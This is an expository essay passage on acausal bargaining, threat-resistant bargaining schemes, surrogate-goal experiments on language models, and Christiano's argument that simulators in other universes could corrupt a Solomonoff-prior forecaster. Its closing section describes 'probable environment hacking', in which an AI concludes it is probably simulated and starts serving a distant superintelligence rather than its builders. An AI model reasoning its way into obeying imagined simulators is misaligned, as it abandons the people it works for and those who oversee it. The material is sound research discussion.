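Yudkowsky doubts that capable agents would let anyone win such a race. His reply uses the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to split $10 and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A causal reasoner accepts $1 because it is better than nothing. For the same reason, a causal proposer would give $9 to a responder who visibly insists on it. When both players follow a policy-based theory, each would like to be the one who insists, so the same race arises.

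Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, suggests a way out. Suppose the responder thinks that $5 each is fair. If she refused every lower offer, two people whose ideas of fairness differed by one cent would end up with nothing. If she accepted lower offers, proposers would have no reason to be fair. She should therefore accept them with a probability just low enough that asking for more never pays. When the proposer demands $6, accepting with a probability of 5/6 would give him exactly $5 on average, so she accepts slightly less often than that. In general, she accepts an offer of *q* dollars, where *q* is below 5, with probability

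(5 / (10 − *q*))^1.01.

The exponent supplies the "slightly less".

| Proposer demands | Chance she accepts | Proposer expects | Responder expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | 83.2% | $4.99 | $3.33 |
| $7 | 71.2% | $4.98 | $2.14 |
| $9 | 55.2% | $4.97 | $0.55 |

(Yudkowsky rounds 83.2% to 83% and so gets $4.98 and $3.32 in the second row.)

The arithmetic works, but the responder loses money by following the rule. When the other player demands $6, she gets 67 cents less on average than if she simply took the $4, and the two players together expect $8.32 instead of $10. *Probabilistic Negotiation*, which restates the rule, explains that she shouldn't refuse outright, because the unfair offer could be an honest mistake.

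People already do something similar, but more harshly. In one experiment that Yudkowsky cites, responders accepted $4 in 79% of cases, $3 in 45% and $1 in only 20%. A proposer who offered $5 earned $4.80 on average, and one who offered $3 earned $3.15.

The rule also makes war between the two AIs less likely. If the first demands $6.67 and the second thinks $5 is its fair share, the second accepts about three times in four. That is much better than certain war, but it still leaves a terrible one in four chance of war, even when both AIs are sincere.

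A more basic objection is that the proposer can use the same trick. She could punish responders in proportion to how far their idea of fairness is from her own, which would give them an incentive to adopt hers. Yudkowsky answers that sufficiently capable agents won't reward an opponent for trying to reason one level above them. A critic replied that this is itself an idea of fairness, and asked why most superintelligences should share it. A superintelligence that expected others to simulate it and adapt to what they found would have a reason to be stubborn. Committing itself on that expectation would not be stupid, even if it later met an agent that refused to adapt.

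Yudkowsky admits that nobody has derived his solution from more basic principles. Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, wrote that he had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress. He also didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's advice about one game into a general theory. Still, a responder who follows the rule can avoid rewarding greed without refusing every offer, provided the proposer takes the rule into account before making a demand.

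### When is an offer a threat?

The point of refusing an unfair offer is to discourage people from making demands in the hope that you will give in. Nobody should turn down a field because it yields unfairly little grain, since refusing won't make it yield more. Responders in the ultimatum game seem to understand this, since they are much more willing to accept $2 if they know the experimenter has forbidden the proposer to offer more.

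Even if you know the other side's motives, you may not be able to tell whether an offer is a threat. Suppose the AI with a billion victims began the torture only because it wrongly predicted that you would make a small concession to stop it, and it has committed to continuing until you do. Making the concession would leave both of you better off than you are now, so it looks like a trade, but it is giving in to a threat if the baseline is the situation before the torture began. You and the AI may agree on every fact and still choose different baselines.

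Standard bargaining theory has the same difficulty, because it works out a fair settlement from what would happen if talks failed. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) describes a 1953 model by John Nash in which each player chooses what it will do if there is no agreement, knowing that this choice will affect the settlement. This rewards players for finding ways to hurt each other. In an example from *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, you acquire a weapon that you don't want to use but that your opponent would pay $1,000 to stop you from using. If talks fail, you use it. An agreement therefore saves your opponent $1,000, which the two of you split, so you collect $500 for not using the weapon.

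In the essay, a forum writer called Diffractor would allow only fallback plans that are each side's best response to the other's. If using the weapon leaves you any worse off, you would not use it after talks had failed, so it no longer earns you money. Adopting this restriction means giving up the obvious-sounding rule that gaining an extra option never makes you worse off. For example, a driver whose car was built without a steering wheel does well at Chicken because everyone else swerves. If she installs a wheel, the other drivers can insist that she take her turn at swerving.

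Many pairs of plans may meet Diffractor's condition, and there is no agreed way to choose among them. A commenter also objected that the condition suits agents who make a new decision once talks have failed. An agent that chooses a whole policy might carry out a threat even when doing so hurts it, because the threat is part of the best policy, so its opponent couldn't dismiss the threat as a bluff.

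Diffractor later proposed a different solution called the ROSE value. Its settlement stays the same even if every player gets a button that destroys other players' payoffs, up to any fixed limit. For cases where one person can act freely and the other can only pay, Diffractor proved that the ROSE value is the only solution that resists threats and meets a few other plausible conditions.

A reader found that the ROSE value can underpay a seller who has already made his goods. If a baker has made a loaf that he can only sell or throw away, his customer owes him just one cent for it, because withholding the loaf would only destroy value. The reader suggested that the baker phone her before baking. Refusing to bake would then save him $1 of ingredients, so it is no longer an empty threat, and she has to promise him at least $1.01. Diffractor also found conditional threats that still seemed to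 work against the ROSE value, and has since reported an unfinished replacement that provably stops them.

### Making failed threats harmless

The two sides might reduce the damage when a threat fails even if they don't agree on a baseline. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a way to do this in unpublished work at the centre in 2016, and Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea.

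*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a man whose AI agent runs his business. A rival may threaten to spend $100 on advertisements attacking him unless he leaves the local market. To prepare for this, he gives the agent the surrogate goal of caring as much about stopping the rival from burning $100 as about stopping the advertisements. Burning the money costs the rival the same as running the advertisements, and threatening to burn it is just as likely to succeed, so she can make that threat instead. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, the man loses nothing.

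A designer could protect an AI from threats against its copies in the same way, by making it dread wasted computing time as much as computing time spent on torture. Dave, facing the boxed AI, could not do this for himself, because he can't choose to fear a meaningless calculation as much as he fears pain.

The threatener has to believe that the agent cares equally about both outcomes. If the agent cared less about the burned money, she would go back to the original threat. Even if it cares equally, she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat, so the designer might also make the agent slightly less willing to give in to the harmful one.

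Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give a surrogate goal to language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now several generations old. Their 101 scenarios each paired an ordinary threat with an equally costly threat to burn money. Describing the goal in the prompt worked poorly. Training the model on examples worked much better, as did a three-step procedure in which the model detects the threat to burn money, rewrites it as the ordinary threat it replaces, and answers the rewritten version in a separate session that doesn't mention surrogate goals.

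The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In scenarios where money might burn for some other reason, it changed the models' choices by about 1–5%, compared with about 9% for the trained models. But the models could only give in or refuse, and the experiments did not test whether a threatener would believe the goal was real.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off, no matter how they would otherwise have behaved. Sauerberg and Oesterheld construct another safe Pareto improvement for a version of Chicken in which Ben has a third move, conceding. If he concedes, Ann gets 8 and he gets 0, whatever she does. Swerving is always better for him than conceding, so he would never concede voluntarily.

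Before playing, Ann and Ben sign a binding contract. Each will write "drive on" or "swerve" on a note, and the two notes will determine what they actually do and who pays whom. If Ann writes "drive on" and Ben writes "swerve", he swerves and she pays him 3, which leaves her with 5 and him with 3. If both write "drive on", they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve.

| What they choose | Without the contract (Ann, Ben) | With the contract (Ann, Ben) |
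|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Only Ann drives on | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only Ben drives on | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both drive on | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |

The contract moves every payoff halfway towards 5, so the incentives have the same structure as before. Ann and Ben should write down whatever they would have done in the original game, and neither can end up worse off for having signed. They don't have to agree on who would have won. This follows if they never choose a move that is worse for them whatever the other does, if they play two games with the same structure in the same way, and if they can sign before either has made any other commitment. A commitment race makes the last condition difficult to meet.

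Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove when contracts like this exist. In ordinary Chicken, without the option of conceding, payments between the players are not enough, because every outcome except the crash already has the highest possible total, 6. But the players can promise never to actually crash, and sell an outsider a certificate that pays 24 (the difference between 6 and the crash's total of −18) if both write "drive on". If she expects each to do so with probability 1/6, the certificate is worth 24/36, or two thirds, to her. The players share the price and still play as before. This works in almost any game that isn't a pure contest over a fixed total, as long as the buyer can't influence the play.

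The players still have to choose one contract when several would work. In games with randomly generated payoffs, allowing payments made improvements much more common. It also tended to make that choice harder, because the players could argue over how to divide the gain. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, studied commitments that others can check afterwards, and found that even deciding whether an improvement exists is computationally hard in some settings.

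Distant minds can't sign contracts or pay each other. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, studies a setting that suits them better, in which agents act through programs that can respond to one another. The programs compute the outcome of the agents' original strategies and, if it is a clash, replace it with an outcome that is better for both. Minds that had never exchanged a message would first have to infer each other's programs.

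DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, notes that agents who expect such a safety net may demand more to begin with, and that others may then refuse to take part. He thinks advanced AIs will probably use these methods anyway, but could lose the opportunity by committing too soon. For example, two AIs might each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource before either could check what the other had done.

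### Would distant minds outlaw extortion?

All these proposals concern a few agents at a time. If the universe contains many advanced minds, they might settle on general rules, as societies do. The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued for this in 2023 and called the result "acausal normalcy".

In the usual story, one civilisation simulates another, which is simulating the first, and so on without end. Critch thinks short proofs would be much cheaper. Let *x* be the statement that every member of a group follows some norm, and let □*x* mean that *x* has a proof. A theorem called Payor's lemma says that if the members can prove

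□(□*x* → *x*) → *x*,

they can prove *x*. The assumption is that they will follow the norm if they can prove that a proof of their following it would be enough to make them follow it. The derivation is short:

1. *x* → (□*x* → *x*) is a truth of logic.
2. So □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*), because whatever provably follows from a provable statement is provable too.
3. So □*x* → *x*, by line 2 and the assumption.
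4. So □(□*x* → *x*), because line 3 now has a proof.
5. So *x*, by line 4 and the assumption.

No agent has to simulate another. But the lemma holds for any *x*, including a norm of paying tribute to whoever is strongest, so it can't show that the norms would be good.

Critch's case for good norms is less formal. He argues that a civilisation gains more by doing what many others would reward than by bargaining with one strange partner, so simple rules that almost everyone can accept have an advantage. He expects these rules to include respect for boundaries, such as requiring a civilisation to get others' consent before filling their surroundings with copies of itself. He leaves a full argument for later, and admits that norms are not laws of physics and that people often break them.

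Bostrom (2024) argues in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, a heavily hedged draft, that there is probably a "cosmic host": one or more powerful beings whose preferences and agreements prevail at the largest scale. They could be advanced civilisations in a vast universe, simulators, gods or superintelligences that we build. They might share norms because advanced societies come to want similar things, or because each models the others' choices and adapts its own.

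Bostrom does not say that these norms would forbid extortion. He allows for hosts that range from open conflict to complete unity, and for arrangements in which more powerful civilisations have more votes. He also explains that a host could influence places it can't reach by controlling other places that their inhabitants care about, and acting there according to how it expects those inhabitants to behave. Elga's captors use the same method against Dr. Evil, and a host could use it to enforce a demand for tribute as easily as a ban on extortion.

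He concludes that we have moral and prudential reasons to make any superintelligence we build a good cosmic citizen, and that the host may dislike delays that make us less likely ever to build one. This awkwardly resembles the basilisk, although Bostrom describes no threat. People would again be acting on a guess about what an unseen mind wants, and he accepts that we often don't know what cosmic norms require of us.

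Dai doubts that most minds in such a society would be wise. If AIs learn how to bargain from creatures like us, many may be as easy to exploit as we are, and a small elite might cooperate with each other while exploiting everyone else. Kokotajlo is more hopeful. He points out that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it. Dai replies that human exploiters need their victims alive and working, but a distant exploiter could demand that its victims build an AI that serves it, and would then no longer need them.

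The comparison with governments is also weak because distant minds cannot send police. They could refuse to deal with an extortionist, but refusal would matter only to one that wanted something from them.

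## Could simulators influence an ideal reasoner's predictions?

These responses to threats do not help against the slanted forecast that Paul Christiano described in 2016, because its victims never receive a threat. Their safety depends on whether simulated civilisations could gain control of the forecaster.

### The universal prior

The forecaster uses the universal prior, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s. Take a universal machine *U*, a computer that can run any program, and write both programs and data as strings of 0s and 1s. The weight that the prior gives to data beginning with the string *x* is

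*M*(*x*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*p*)).

The sum covers every program *p* that makes *U* print an output beginning with *x*, except programs that only add bits to the end of another program in the sum. The length of *p* in bits is ℓ(*p*). If someone wrote programs by tossing a fair coin for each bit, the chance of producing a particular 10-bit program would be 2^−10, or 1 in 1,024, and each extra bit would halve it.

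The forecaster finds the probability that the next bit is a 1 by dividing *M*(*x*1) by *M*(*x*). Suppose that only two programs fit the data so far. One is 10 bits long and would print a 0 next, and the other is 13 bits long and would print a 1. The first has eight times the weight of the second, so the forecaster gives 0 a probability of 8/9. If the next bit is a 1, the forecaster permanently rules out the shorter program.

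Theorists treat this as an ideal of prediction because the forecaster can learn any pattern that a program can produce. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, cite the main guarantee, which is that if a program of *K* bits generates the data, the forecaster makes at most *K* mistakes, however long it keeps predicting. The programs' weights initially sum to at most 1. Each mistake eliminates the programs that predicted the wrong bit, which held at least half of the remaining weight. After *K* + 1 mistakes, at most 2^−(*K* + 1) would remain, which is impossible because the true program alone still has 2^−*K*.

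The guarantee limits how many mistakes a forecaster makes, but not how much harm each mistake does. A forecaster that makes one mistake in a million years easily satisfies it, even if that mistake ruins everyone who relied on the forecast.

### Christiano's argument

Suppose that people feed a camera's recordings to the forecaster and base important decisions on what it predicts the camera will show next. They hope the forecaster will give most of the weight to an honest program, which simulates our universe and prints what the camera records. The laws of physics may be short, but the program must also pick out one camera on one planet, follow it through space and describe how it turns light into bits.

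Christiano argued that another kind of program might produce the same data with fewer bits:

1. Some very short programs compute a whole universe with simple laws and print what happens at some place in it.
2. If such a universe runs for long enough, intelligent life will probably appear and spread. This adds nothing to the program's length, because life develops from the laws.
3. Some of the inhabitants work out their physics, see how short a program could produce it, and realise that their universe has a large weight in the universal prior.
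4. They work out which civilisations elsewhere would use the prior for important decisions, and what data those civilisations would feed it.
5. They identify the places in their own universe that a short program would be most likely to read from, and arrange matter there to spell out the same data.
6. Their output matches the camera's recordings, so their program stays in the running.
7. At a moment that matters, they spell out something false.

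In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu gives the example of people asking the forecaster which program to write and run next. The manipulators could supply a program that pursues their goals, or even one that recreates them in our universe.

Xu also uses a joke programming language to show how an indirect program can be the shortest one. Programmers must type every character ten times, except for text inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any long program is then to put ordinary code inside quotation marks and add a brief command to run it. If the outer language had any safety features, the quoted code would bypass them. In the same way, the shortest program that predicts our camera might do so by simulating a universe whose inhabitants have their own goals.

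A program that predicts accurately and then gives deliberately false predictions need not be longer than one that only predicts accurately, because no one has to write the false predictions into it. Here the program contains only the laws of a universe and an instruction for reading from it, and the universe's inhabitants decide to falsify the predictions.

### Comparing the lengths

As long as two programs match the data, their relative weight depends only on their lengths. If the honest program has *h* bits and the manipulators' program has *m* bits, the manipulators' program has 2^(*h* − *m*) times the weight of the honest one. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the comparison.

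| Bits needed for | Honest program | Manipulators' program |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state of the universe | 200 | 200 |
| Where and how to read the output | 150 | 20 |
| The inhabitants' decision to try this | 0 | 10 |
| Their choice of this camera as a target | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 350 | 330 |

The manipulators' program is 20 bits shorter than the honest one, so it has 2^20, or about a million, times the weight. When the two programs first disagree, the forecaster gives the honest prediction a probability of about one in a million. If the manipulators' program were 20 bits longer instead, their prediction would get that probability, and they would have almost no influence. The argument therefore depends on a small difference between the lengths of two long programs, and nobody can calculate either length.

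A universe's inhabitants lose bits when they choose a particular plan, because only part of the universe's weight goes to the histories in which they choose it. They lose about 10 bits if the probability that they try to manipulate forecasters is 1 in 1,000, and about 7 if it is 1 in 100.

The manipulators can make up for this by being selective. An honest program has to distinguish our camera from every other place in the universe, including empty space and the insides of stars, while the manipulators consider only data that feed into important decisions. In Christiano's example, one string in a quadrillion is worth influencing, which saves them about 50 bits (the base-2 logarithm of a quadrillion). Xu adds that they can concentrate on forecasters whose universal machine gives the manipulators' universe a short description. He guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion civilisations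 would use such a machine, which would save another 20 to 30 bits.

Xu also estimates how long a manipulators' program would be, using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. Programmers competing to write the shortest code have fitted the rules into 6 bytes. Xu adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern, enough to describe an 8-by-8 square of cells, and a few more for an instruction to read the output. His total is about 16 bytes, and he suggests 10 to 1,000 as a reasonable range. He thinks the honest program would need at least a megabyte. The rules do fit into 6 bytes in some languages, but the size of the starting pattern is a guess, and nobody has shown that so small a pattern can grow into intelligent life.

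### Finding the output

Michael Cohen, an AI researcher, objects to the fifth step. He imagines a universe computed on a computer's work tapes while the computer prints its results on a separate output tape. Nothing on the work tapes depends on what has been printed, so the universe's inhabitants could not learn anything about the output by experiment. For every program that prints a 1 when the computer is in a certain state, an equally short program computes the same universe and prints a 0 instead.

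In Cohen's example, the machine has 80 output instructions, each of which might print a 0, print a 1 or do nothing. Guessing the right one of the 3^80 combinations carries a penalty of about 127 bits, more than six times the manipulators' lead in the table.

The inhabitants could still infer that if someone is running their universe to make predictions, its output must have matched the data so far. Cohen concludes that they should carry on as normal. A deliberate lie would get their program thrown out, and he expects few of them to risk the end of their world for one chance to mislead strangers.

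In a 2021 discussion, Christiano answered with a story about a civilisation that discovers its universe is a tiny program and spends a billion billion years studying what to do. Different short programs might read from different places, so the civilisation arranges matter in patterns the size of stars, encodes messages in its most energetic experiments and builds vast numbers of cameras, without ever finding out whether any of this works.

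Most programs that compute this civilisation's universe will read from somewhere useless, but so will most programs that compute ours. Christiano points out that a camera on Earth is very awkward for a program to find, because its makers never considered how to make it easy. The manipulators only have to make the place they want read easier to find than the camera. He concedes that the camera has the advantages of appearing earlier in its universe's history and having fewer interesting things around it to compete with.

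This is a good answer to the claim that guessing is hopeless. An honest program also has to specify what the machine prints, so Cohen's 127 bits don't count only against the manipulators. But the manipulators have to guess instructions that an honest program already contains, and it is unclear how much of that disadvantage they would make up by trying many places at once.

A simple program would also tend to start printing at the first moment of its universe, long before anyone lived there. Xu answers that some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, so a program can postpone its start without becoming much longer. In another discussion, a reader suggested that the program might wait for a rare signal that only a civilisation would produce. The honest program has the same problem, because it must specify when the camera's recordings begin.

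Cohen's other main objection is that a program could select important data streams directly, without any living things. It would get the benefit of being selective and never give deliberately false predictions. Christiano thinks this program would be too long because it would have to contain a description of the universal prior, and he expects the simplest universes to have much shorter descriptions. Cohen thinks it is just as roundabout to evolve life that does the same calculation. The two had discussed this before without settling it, and it is hard to see how they could without measuring the lengths of both programs.

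### Nobody inside a program can run the prior

The blogger nostalgebraist objects to the fourth step. The universal prior is uncomputable, meaning that no program can calculate it exactly. To do so, a program would have to determine whether each other program will ever print the required data, and one that has printed nothing for a million years might still print it tomorrow. The manipulators live inside programs, so they can't calculate the universal prior or simulate anyone who does. They can only study people who use a computable substitute.

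Such people would want answers quickly, so their substitute would probably give more weight to fast programs. The manipulators' program is short but extremely slow, since it has to compute whole galaxies before it prints anything useful. Nostalgebraist concludes that the manipulators can influence the universal prior but can't reason about its users, and that they can reason about users of faster methods but can't influence them.

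The manipulators would also have to simulate themselves, because a forecaster worth manipulating has to run their program, and they would be simulating the forecaster's world. Each layer runs more slowly than the one outside it, so by the time their simulation showed the forecaster reading their message, the same moment in their own history would be long past.

One reader replied that people often influence things they can't simulate. If a government consults ten experts, one of them can guess whom it will trust and where the others are weak without simulating the government. Nostalgebraist had conceded that rough knowledge might be enough, but thought nobody had shown that it was. Each simulated forecaster would contain a rougher version of the one before, and small errors might grow until the innermost layers looked nothing like the outermost.

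Christiano and others have studied a way to avoid this circularity by giving each program access to an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including the program asking. The oracle sometimes answers at random to avoid contradicting itself, as when a program tries to do the opposite of whatever it predicts. Another reader suspected that the manipulators' messages would then become random noise. The first reader replied that some messages could still carry information. If only two of 2^100 possible messages were consistent with the oracle's answers, for example, the manipulators would still have sent 99 bits. Both agreed that they needed a proper mathematical model, which neither had.

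### The choice of machine

Defenders of the universal prior often describe computable substitutes as approximations to an ideal. The philosopher Sven Neth argues that this conflicts with their answer to the problem that the prior depends on the choice of universal machine. On most familiar machines, "print 0 forever" is shorter than "print ten 0s and then 1s forever", but someone could design a machine on which it is longer. Their usual answer is that the choice hardly matters in the long run. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a translating program of fixed length, and with enough data all versions of the prior almost certainly converge.

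Neth shows that computable approximations need not agree, using an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable forecaster, we can construct a sequence by repeatedly writing down the opposite of what it predicts next. A program can produce this sequence, but the forecaster will never predict it better than a coin toss would, and must give the whole infinite sequence a probability of zero. Another forecaster may fail on a different sequence. Two approximations can therefore receive the same evidence and move towards complete disagreement.

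This weakens Christiano's argument as well as the case for the prior. A result about the universal prior doesn't automatically apply to every forecaster someone could build, and the manipulators' advantage may depend on which machine the builders chose. Xu suggests that the builders could exploit this by using the precise details of some historical record to choose the machine. Manipulators would then have to reconstruct that record before they knew which prior to target, though some might have enough computing power to do it.

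For an agent that acts as well as predicts, a bad choice of machine can be disastrous. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, an ideal agent that uses a universal prior to choose the acts it expects to bring the most reward. For any computable way of behaving, however pointless, they choose a machine that gives extra weight to a world that looks normal as long as the agent behaves that way. If the agent ever does anything else, it goes to what they call "hell" and never gets any reward again.

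"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" proves that, for any small number *ε*, some universal prior makes an agent obey a given computable policy for as long as it expects obedience to bring a reward greater than *ε*, on a scale from 0 to 1. The prior gives odds of 1 to *ε* in favour of a world where disobedience leads to hell, meaning zero reward forever. If *ε* is 0.01, the agent is about 99% sure that it is in that world, so it expects at most about 0.0099 from disobeying and more than 0.01 from obeying. While it obeys, it never discovers that the hell doesn't exist.

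This agent behaves like someone who gives in to a threat, although nobody has threatened it. Leike and Hutter give a full proof, unlike Christiano, but they choose a machine that produces the result. They don't show that a more ordinary choice would have the same effect, or that a simulated civilisation could cause it.

### Rival manipulators

If many universes contain manipulators, the manipulators will want different things, and their efforts might cancel out. They could foresee this and decide not to try. Xu replies that a universe's weight falls so quickly with the length of its description that one universe might dominate. A universe whose description is 10 bits shorter than its nearest rival's has about a thousand times the weight. And if a hundred universes had equal weight, the manipulators in each could act with a probability of 1% and expect a hundredth of the benefit without interfering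 with the others.

Simulators might also prefer to use their computers for something else. Xu thinks that studying other universes would be worth the computing power because the amount needed doesn't grow much with the number of targets. This is less convincing if a successful lie requires very precise knowledge of each target's history, because every target would then need its own simulation, which would take a lot of computing power.

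Nostalgebraist gives a better reason for beings inside programs to hold back from manipulating a forecaster. They may also be trying to work out which program they are in, and would not want others to corrupt their evidence. If they all reason alike, they should leave each other alone, just as a policy-based reasoner cooperates with a copy in the prisoner's dilemma. This protects forecasters that are much like the manipulators, but not a powerful, naive forecaster, because its manipulators don't expect to be in its position.

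### What if the forecaster is right?

Cole Wyeth, who studies the theory of AIXI, used to reject the argument for a different reason. He thought that if the best possible method of prediction assigns a high probability to our being in a simulation whose owners are about to intervene, we should take that seriously too. On this view, a forecaster whose probabilities are correct has not been deceived. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), he explains why he came to think the probabilities might be wrong.

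People who build a forecaster know that it runs on a computer somewhere in their world. The universal prior doesn't include this knowledge. It treats the data as a stream from outside that could have come from anywhere, even a dust cloud or the middle of a star, so an honest program needs bits to specify that the data come from a sensor attached to a decision maker. The manipulators' program can leave out many of these bits, because manipulators would only bother to simulate decision makers. Wyeth now thinks that the prior treats an unsurprising fact as surprising, and that this mistake might be what lets manipulators influence the predictions.

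In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to define and prove the failures that critics expect when AIXI is part of the world it reasons about. They focus on a version that uses the universal prior to predict its own actions as well as its observations. Their work supports the critics' general diagnosis, but a forecaster can misunderstand its place in the world without being exploitable.

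In a comparison that influenced Wyeth's discussion, Wei Dai described two civilisations with the same laws of physics. Predictoria uses the universal prior, and Adversaria runs simulations of Predictoria and can intervene in them. The program for the real Predictoria contains the laws, Predictoria's starting conditions and directions for finding the planet. The program for a simulated Predictoria contains the laws, Adversaria's starting conditions and directions for finding the simulation. Adversaria's technology and plans develop from its starting conditions without further instructions, so the second program may be no longer than the first.

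Dai added that a trillion such simulations would together far outweigh the original. Wyeth denies that running a trillion simulations multiplies their weight by a trillion. A program must specify one simulation, and picking one out of a trillion takes about 40 bits, which divides its weight by about a trillion. Elga's captors can gain leverage by making more copies, but under the universal prior, copies that are equally hard to pick out mostly divide a fixed amount of weight between them.

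Adversaria would also lose influence over time. A program that predicts an intervention has to specify when it happens, and only a few moments have short descriptions. As these moments pass without an intervention, the forecaster gradually learns that it isn't in that kind of simulation. Wyeth warns that this learning could be slow, and that fear of an intervention might affect forecasts for many years, especially around important decisions.

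He then lists what Adversaria needs. Its universe must be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early. The inhabitants must care a great deal about other universes, have a lot of computing power, and perhaps coordinate with rivals whom they can't fully predict. Predictoria must be simple enough to simulate, yet able to reason about Adversaria. Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument but guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". He compares the argument to reasoning that, because you were unlikely to be a thinking being instead of a rock, a thinking being who takes an interest in you probably made the universe.

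A reader of his essay proposed that a forecaster could deter manipulators by ignoring them, just as someone known for refusing blackmail deters blackmailers. Others answered that an agent has to use its beliefs to work out what situation it is in before any decision theory can help. A corrupted prediction looks like any other belief about what will happen next, with nothing to show that it comes from a manipulator.

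### Without the universal prior

David Matolcsi (2024) argues in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* that the universal prior is a distraction. He imagines an honest, superintelligent Oracle that predicts the observable results of decisions. Humanity is in a dispute with its alien neighbours and asks the Oracle whether the President will be satisfied in ten years if humanity goes to war, and whether the President will be satisfied in ten years if humanity gives in to the aliens' demands.

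War would turn out better by any normal calculation. But the Oracle reasons that simulating an Oracle at a turning point in history takes few resources, so it is probably in one of many simulations whose makers want to influence real Oracles. It judges that the aliens' values are more common among civilisations than humanity's, so the simulators probably favour the aliens. They would therefore show a satisfied President after a surrender and a dissatisfied one after a war. The Oracle predicts these same reactions, and humanity hands over its border planets.

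A farmer on one of these planets objects that he is probably real, because nobody would simulate his whole life just to fool an Oracle. The Oracle replies that this would be a fair point if the farmer existed. The farmer and the Oracle have good reasons to assign different probabilities to being simulated, so people who adopt the Oracle's probabilities may be using the wrong ones for themselves.

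Matolcsi thinks the larger mistake is to ask for probabilities. Suppose there are a million simulated Oracles for every real one, but the real Oracle's decision affects a billion times as much as each simulated one's. An Oracle is then almost certainly simulated, but the real decision matters a thousand times as much as all the simulated ones together. People who care about the total effect of their choice should therefore act as if they were real. This reasoning is sound for them, provided that simulated decisions do have so much less effect. Selfish people can't use it so easily, and Matolcsi admits that he has no good answer for them.

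Matolcsi's version is easier to follow, but it needs a large number of simulations, while Christiano's needs only one that a short program can find. Matolcsi uses the universal prior only for the case of an infinite universe, where there may be infinitely many real and simulated Oracles, so counting them can't show which kind is more common. He also doubts that any version of the argument matters in practice, at least for now, because people will have more ordinary problems building a truthful Oracle and relying on it.

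Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, takes the danger more seriously. In a review posted under Xu's essay, she argues that manipulation requires only that the victim prefer simple explanations, try to explain its own observations as if from outside the world, and be intelligent enough to work out what simulators in other universes would want. Many prediction methods might meet these conditions, including some that a real computer could run.

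Penalising slow programs might help. One such method, the speed prior, in effect divides a program's weight by the number of steps it takes. A program that needs 10^60 steps to simulate a universe loses about 199 bits, while a shortcut that needs a trillion steps loses only about 40. But a program that accurately simulated our own universe would be slow too, so the most weight would go to some fast method of prediction whose workings nobody chose. Xu reports that the AI researcher Evan Hubinger worries that even a fast program might search for another predictor and rely on it, and that this predictor might have goals of its own.

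One of Kosoy's readers was confident that no theory about distant simulators could persuade him to stab his family, and asked why a sensible machine should be easier to persuade. Kosoy replied that people feel this way because they have not yet had good reason to trust any such theory. She asked him to imagine one that correctly explained the exact values of physical constants when nothing else could. That would be a serious reason to believe in simulators, but nobody has such a theory, and without one a person has no grounds for changing a forecast, let alone a plan, to suit the simulators.

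A proof that manipulators influence the universal prior's predictions would have to specify a machine, define manipulation, and compare the total weight of the honest and manipulative programs. Nobody has produced one, or proved that the prior is safe. One of Wyeth's readers argued that limits on a forecaster's total error should be reassuring. Another objected that a manipulator can stay within those limits by saving its lie for the right moment, or by lying about the results of options that people then don't choose, since nobody will check those predictions. This second reader offered perhaps $400 for an essay explaining why he was wrong.

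## Should an AI fear that it is being simulated?

Unlike a forecaster, which only answers questions, an AI that acts on its own has to work out where it is and whose instructions it is receiving. If it decides that it is probably in a simulation, it may start to serve the simulator instead of the people who built it.

### Why a program may be easier to trap

Dave could doubt that the boxed AI knew enough to duplicate him, because nobody can copy a human brain. An AI can't rely on the same doubt, because it is a file, and anyone who gets the file can run as many exact copies as their computers allow and give each one the same inputs. It also can't rule out being simulated on the grounds that computers have no experiences, as a person might, because it runs on a computer whether or not its surroundings are simulated.

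People's best protection against Roko's AI is that they know too little to predict it, but a very capable AI might be able to. If the capable AI could prove how some distant superintelligence would behave, it would be in the position of Alice, who had read Bob's code, and it might have a real reason to respond to a mind it had never met.

The distant superintelligence would have difficulties too. It doesn't have the AI's file, so it has to guess which AIs the people of Earth would build, perhaps by simulating many civilisations like ours. It also can't tell the AI what it wants, so the AI has to work that out for itself. One forum commenter pointed out that the real AI cannot receive a message, so a copy that received one would know it was a copy.

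### Probable environment hacking

Yudkowsky calls the danger "probable environment hacking". He credits Christiano with noticing the security problem and Nelson with an earlier, less general version of the idea.

Suppose that people design an AI to do what they mean and not just what they type. All it observes is keystrokes, so it has to infer who is causing them and then work out what that person really wants. A distant superintelligence could exploit this design as follows:

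1. It simulates a great many AIs that cannot tell themselves apart from the real one, and gives them the same keystrokes.
2. The real AI works out that these simulations exist and concludes that it is probably in one of them.
3. It infers that the "programmer" behind its keystrokes is probably something the superintelligence created, with whatever wishes the superintelligence chose.
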